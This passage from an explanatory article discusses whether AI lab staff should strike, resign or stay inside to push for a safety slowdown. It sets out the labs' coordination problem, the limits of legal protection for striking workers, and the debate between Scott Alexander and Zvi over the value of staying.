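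But those biologists had few competitors who could carry on without them. In AI, if researchers at one company stopped, the next company would catch up. One reader of the LessWrong proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would need their staff to join too. Leo Gao wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The heads of the companies say much the same, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

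AI companies' staff may be better placed than their employers to agree on a slowdown. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they made such an agreement. American law is less strict about agreements between groups of workers. In a hypothetical example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's staff agree to strike if their company builds a looped transformer, and OpenAI's staff then refuse to build one. Neither company would have to worry about the other racing ahead, although Meta or DeepSeek still could. The blog acknowledges that such a deal might be borderline legal.

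The legal protection has gaps too. An American company can't fire employees for striking over working conditions, which might include plans to automate their jobs, but it can hire replacements during the strike. It can fire employees who strike purely because they think a model endangers the public. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after accusing them of leaking information, and other staff will have noticed, whether or not the accusations were true. Astral Codex Ten believes they were false.

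Astral Codex Ten also thinks researchers should act soon, because AI could begin to make them replaceable as early as 2027.

### Is it better to stay?

Many worried researchers stay because they think they can do more good inside. A 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department described staff at several labs who feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helps run the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to hold companies to their safety promises. She advised people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

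Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues against telling every worried employee to quit. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If the race continues, he wants AI companies to employ as many people as possible who take the danger seriously, and mass resignations would remove those people. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works.

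Alexander's argument is strongest for safety researchers, since a company that lost them might train the same models with fewer checks. It is weaker for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable and whose replacement will probably do that about equally well. Zvi seems right that Coxon's resignation got people's attention, but part of its force came from colleagues still at Anthropic who said he was telling the truth. If they had all resigned with him, the company would have had fewer internal critics when it decided what to train next.

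Influence is also a convenient reason to keep a well-paid job, and it is hard for anyone, including the employee herself, to check whether she has any. She could make this easier to check by telling her colleagues in advance what would make her leave, such as an order to build a model whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Astral Codex Ten points out that an employee who is ready to quit can also first threaten to leave unless the company changes something. No group of frontier researchers seems to have publicly made that threat over safety.
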